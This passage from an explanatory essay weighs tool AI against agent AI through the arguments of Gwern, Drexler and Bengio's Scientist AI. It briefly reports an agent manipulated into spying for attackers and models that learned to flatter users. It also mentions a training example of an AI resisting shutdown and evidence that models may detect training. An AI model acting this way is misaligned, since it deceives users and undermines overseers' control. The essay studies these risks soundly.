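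A long time horizon also doesn't show that an agent will do only what its developers intended. Liu and colleagues cite a case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into spying on about 30 targets. The agent carried out roughly 80% to 90% of the attack by itself.

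## Can very capable AI remain a tool?

Developers decide how much of a job to give a language model and how much to leave to a person. Karnofsky expected them to leave people the final step. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, gives two reasons to expect the opposite. Having a person approve each step slows a system down, and a system that chooses its own actions learns better. Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagree, and each has proposed a way to build very capable AI that is not a general agent.

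### Waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a person's review takes a fraction r of the total time, and the rest becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

If a person accounts for a fraction r of the time a system takes to make each decision, speeding up the rest of the system can make decisions at most 1/r times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person who oversees a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the time each decision takes, so improving the program can at most double the speed.

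Suppose the person takes one second and the program also takes one second, until its developers improve it:

| Program's time | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | 1 second | 2 times as fast |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 11 times as fast |
| 0.01 seconds | 1.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 101 times as fast |

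Each time a program improves, a firm loses more by waiting for the person who supervises it, because that person works no faster than before. Gwern infers that firms may eventually prefer an unsupervised program even if it is worse in other respects.

People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where players may consult engines, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the engine's suggestions. According to Gwern, human errors, some as trivial as a mouse slip, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

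Amdahl's law matters much less when review takes a small share of the total time. A driver who spends ten seconds checking the route for a 40-minute journey makes the trip less than half a per cent longer. A supervisor can also set limits in advance or check a sample of decisions afterwards. Drexler distinguishes taking part in AI research from guiding and monitoring it, and argues that people can guide and monitor it without slowing its fastest steps. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

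That pressure favours autonomy, which is only one of the things people mean by agency. A chess engine that plays without a human partner, for example, can still choose only from legal chess moves.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that tools will be less intelligent than agents. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 strengths of a solution and wants the weakest one that works, knowing that every stronger one will work too. A program that learns from randomly chosen tests may need results for most of the 1,000 to identify it. A program that chooses each test based on the last result can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs only ten tests.

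Gwern finds useful choices like this at every level of AI. Some networks choose which parts of their input to focus on or how long to keep computing, and some training methods choose the most informative examples. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that had never occurred in those games. A robot arm may also have to experiment, because a program that learned only from a record of random arm movements would probably have no successful grips to imitate.

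Choosing helps in these examples, but most of the choices have no effect outside a computer. Halving a range is a standard search algorithm, and A* also chooses which place to expand next. In Skalse's terms, such choices can improve a solver without making it an environment optimiser. Even AlphaGo's experiments took place in simulated games.

The robot arm is a better example because the data it needs do not exist until something moves. But a program can recommend an experiment and let a person run it, as Karnofsky suggested. The main drawback is delay, so this part of the intelligence argument depends on the economic one.

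Gwern replies that there is no firm boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and that a program can do more when it can model and control more of its surroundings. He suggests that even Google Maps may be a "secret agent", because Google presumably tests which changes to the app increase its use, and collects data on traffic that the app's directions have altered. This could well be true of Google and its app taken as a single system. But counting the company as part of the system is like counting a thermostat's designers as part of the thermostat. If Google stopped testing changes, the route search would work exactly as before.

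His clearer example is YouTube, which switched from predicting the next video a user would watch to using a reinforcement learning method that took later effects into account. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The company gained by changing the program's own objective.

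### Can an agent always do what a tool does?

Gwern gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. It can therefore match a tool when other actions don't help, and do better when they do.

This is true of a perfect decision-maker, because adding options never makes the best one worse. But a system that learns has to discover which options are good. Gwern states that the claim therefore assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

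Suppose a tool's answers are worth 10 points per task. An agent can give the same answers or act in one of five other ways. Four of these are worth nothing and one is worth 12 points. If the agent tries each of the five ways five times, it earns 60 points from its first 25 tasks, while the tool earns 250. If it then uses only the best one, it gains 2 points on the tool with every task and catches up after 120 tasks in total. Over 100 tasks, it earns 960 points and the tool earns 1,000.

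The proof also assumes that the score measures what people want. With more options, the chess engine that counted wins on a website scored higher but abandoned the game its user wanted it to play. Karnofsky preferred tools because he thought they would be safer, and a proof that agents can score higher does not address that concern. The proof does support Gwern's prediction about what companies will build, provided companies care about the same score.

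### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler agrees that AI could become far more capable than people at every task, but denies that this requires a general agent. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, consists of many systems that each perform a limited task. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) calls the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" because he thinks it describes how people already develop AI as well as how they should.

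Bostrom objected that people could never write special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy, because there are too many and they keep changing. Drexler replied that developing a new service is itself a service. Suppose a hospital needs leaflets in a language that no translation program covers. One system could interpret the request, others could propose designs, build a translator and test it, and another could monitor the translator in use. Together they can meet new needs, although none is a general agent.

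If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can also automate the tasks that make up AI research, and each improvement will speed up the next. Drexler concludes that rapid improvement does not require a machine that rewrites itself. AlphaEvolve is a fairly good example, because it improves algorithms but returns only code, and a person defines each problem.

Drexler would prevent AI systems from becoming agents mainly by limiting their tasks. A translation system, for example, would receive a text, return a translation and stop. Developers would also control what information and computing power each system gets, and would keep the systems that build and train software separate from the finished products, which would not modify themselves in use.

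Drexler allows a service to have broad knowledge of the world. A translator could benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering and still only translate. He argues that optimising it harder for quality and efficiency would make it more focused, because any computation used for something else would be wasted. If he is right, a system with broad knowledge can be safe because it is optimised for one task, whereas a chess engine is safe because it can represent only chess.

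He also separates giving good advice from getting people to accept it. Suppose a program advises a bakery on two plans:

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit if the owner follows it | £10,000 | £6,000 |
| Chance that the owner will follow it | 30% | 90% |
| Expected extra profit from recommending it | £3,000 | £5,400 |

A program that maximises the figure in the last row recommends Y. It could do even better by talking the owner into X, because raising the chance of acceptance to 80% would increase X's expected profit to £8,000. A program that scores plans only by what would happen if the owner followed them recommends X and gains nothing from persuasion. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's worry about explanations, but it requires developers to choose the second way of scoring. Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are harmfully appealing.

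The main objection to Drexler's model is that limited parts can form a system that is not limited in the same way. Searching for fares, filling in a form and making a payment are all bounded services, but connecting them in a loop with a language model produces a booking agent. Drexler argues that a group of systems is not equivalent to a single agent maximising one utility function, but he says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

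Some people may want a general agent even if AI services can do all useful work. An investor might prefer a program that makes money by any available means, without supervision. Drexler thinks there would be little incentive to build risky general agents once the services existed. But he accepts that the services could make such agents easier to build and could help people who want to do harm.

### Prediction without goals

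Unlike Drexler's many bounded services, the system Bengio wants to build could answer questions about almost anything, but it would have no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Scientists could use it in their research, and it could also check the actions that AI agents propose.

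In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea. LawZero treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the range of actions open to a system. It aims to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how very capable AI could remain a tool. They think current language models may pick up unwanted goals by imitating people and by being rewarded for answers people like. Their first remedy is to label the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a text contains "I must not let them switch me off", the system has to explain why somebody wrote it, and does not learn to write such things itself.

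The second is "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards the system for the effects of releasing its predictions. Suppose a program forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 90% chance of failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 90% of the time. If it publishes 20%, most customers stay and the bank fails 20% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average squared error is 0.09 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A training process that scored forecasts after their release would therefore reward the 90% forecast more, even though publishing it makes the bank more likely to fail.

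Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing by ruining the bank. Separate code would choose between the two forecasts by explicit rules that people could inspect. The code would also withhold an answer if releasing it raised the predicted odds of harm by more than a set limit. For example, if releasing an answer about chemistry raised the chance of harm from 1% to 5%, the odds would rise about fivefold, and a system with a threefold limit would withhold the answer.

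Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They define R by grouping all possible predictors according to how well each fits the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training does not reward causing harm.

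Both are arguments about what training is likely to do, and the theorem gives neither number. The method also needs software that labels the data correctly, and the paper gives requirements for that software but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

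LawZero's researchers have published an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it read a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence it was. The models could often answer perfectly. With examples, they could also learn to tell apart two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers sometimes use in training. The researchers suggest that models might therefore be able to detect when they are being trained. This finding is relevant to safety, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

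The most serious objection is that a predictor with no goals can still become the central part of an agent. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how this can happen. Somebody asks the system what to do to achieve a goal, carries out its answer, reports what happened and asks again. The safety case published in 2026 addresses the danger that a predictor will acquire goals of its own, but not the danger that somebody will give it goals. It explicitly excludes deliberate misuse and agents built on top of the predictor, and it does not cover honest mistakes.

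LawZero was founded to build AI without goals, but it says agentic extensions are now among its research directions, so it expects people to want systems that act. It plans to put any agency in separate code that people can inspect, and to have the predictor check each action.

Money does not seem to be the immediate obstacle. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, partly for the computing power it needs to work at a larger scale, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

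### What happened after 2012

Language models became general before they became very agentic, which neither side of the debate between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky clearly predicted. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions on almost any subject, but METR put its time horizon at only a few minutes. Karnofsky was right that a general system could work by showing answers to people. But he had imagined a program that compared possible actions and reported the best, while these models learned mainly by predicting text.

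Yudkowsky expected it to be hard to build a program that gives people useful explanations. Language models turned out to be good at this, even though nobody programmed what they should mention. But developers also trained them on users' approval, and some models learned to flatter users. This is a mild version of his concern that a program would choose explanations for their effect on the reader.

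Tallinn's prediction that a trivial "master" program could turn a powerful tool into an agent has held up best. The software around today's agents is more elaborate than that but works in much the same way, and many such agents were on the market by the end of 2025.

This supports Gwern's economic argument, but the evidence on his intelligence argument is mixed. Language models gained very broad abilities from a fixed collection of text, without choosing what to read or trying anything out, so generality needed much less agency than he suggested. But developers later improved the models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and error. Gwern also notes that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents convincingly although it had only learned to predict text. He had thought the danger of tools behaving like agents was mostly theoretical until he saw this.

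Drexler's account partly fits what happened. Companies sell AI as services, and they usually train a model centrally and then release a version that does not retrain itself. But he used translation as an example of a specialised service, and people now use the same language model to translate, write code and book flights. The limits on the model's task come from the product around it, and a developer can remove them.

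Agents are also used in science. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the written paper. Despite its name, it is nearly the opposite of Bengio's Scientist AI. One paper written by the Vector Institute's system passed peer review for a workshop at a major conference in 2025, though workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, discusses similar systems connected to automated laboratories. These systems propose an experiment, run it and use the results to plan the next. ARIA says this work is at an early stage.

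Narrow scientific systems still exist, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists foundation models, large networks that researchers adapt to particular tasks, separately from agents in the physical, life and earth sciences. A weather model's work can end with the forecast. Letting it browse the web or make purchases would not make the forecast more accurate. Gwern's argument implies that the forecast might improve if the model could choose where to launch weather balloons. But a balloon flight takes a couple of hours, so a meteorologist could spend a minute checking the model's suggestion with little added delay.
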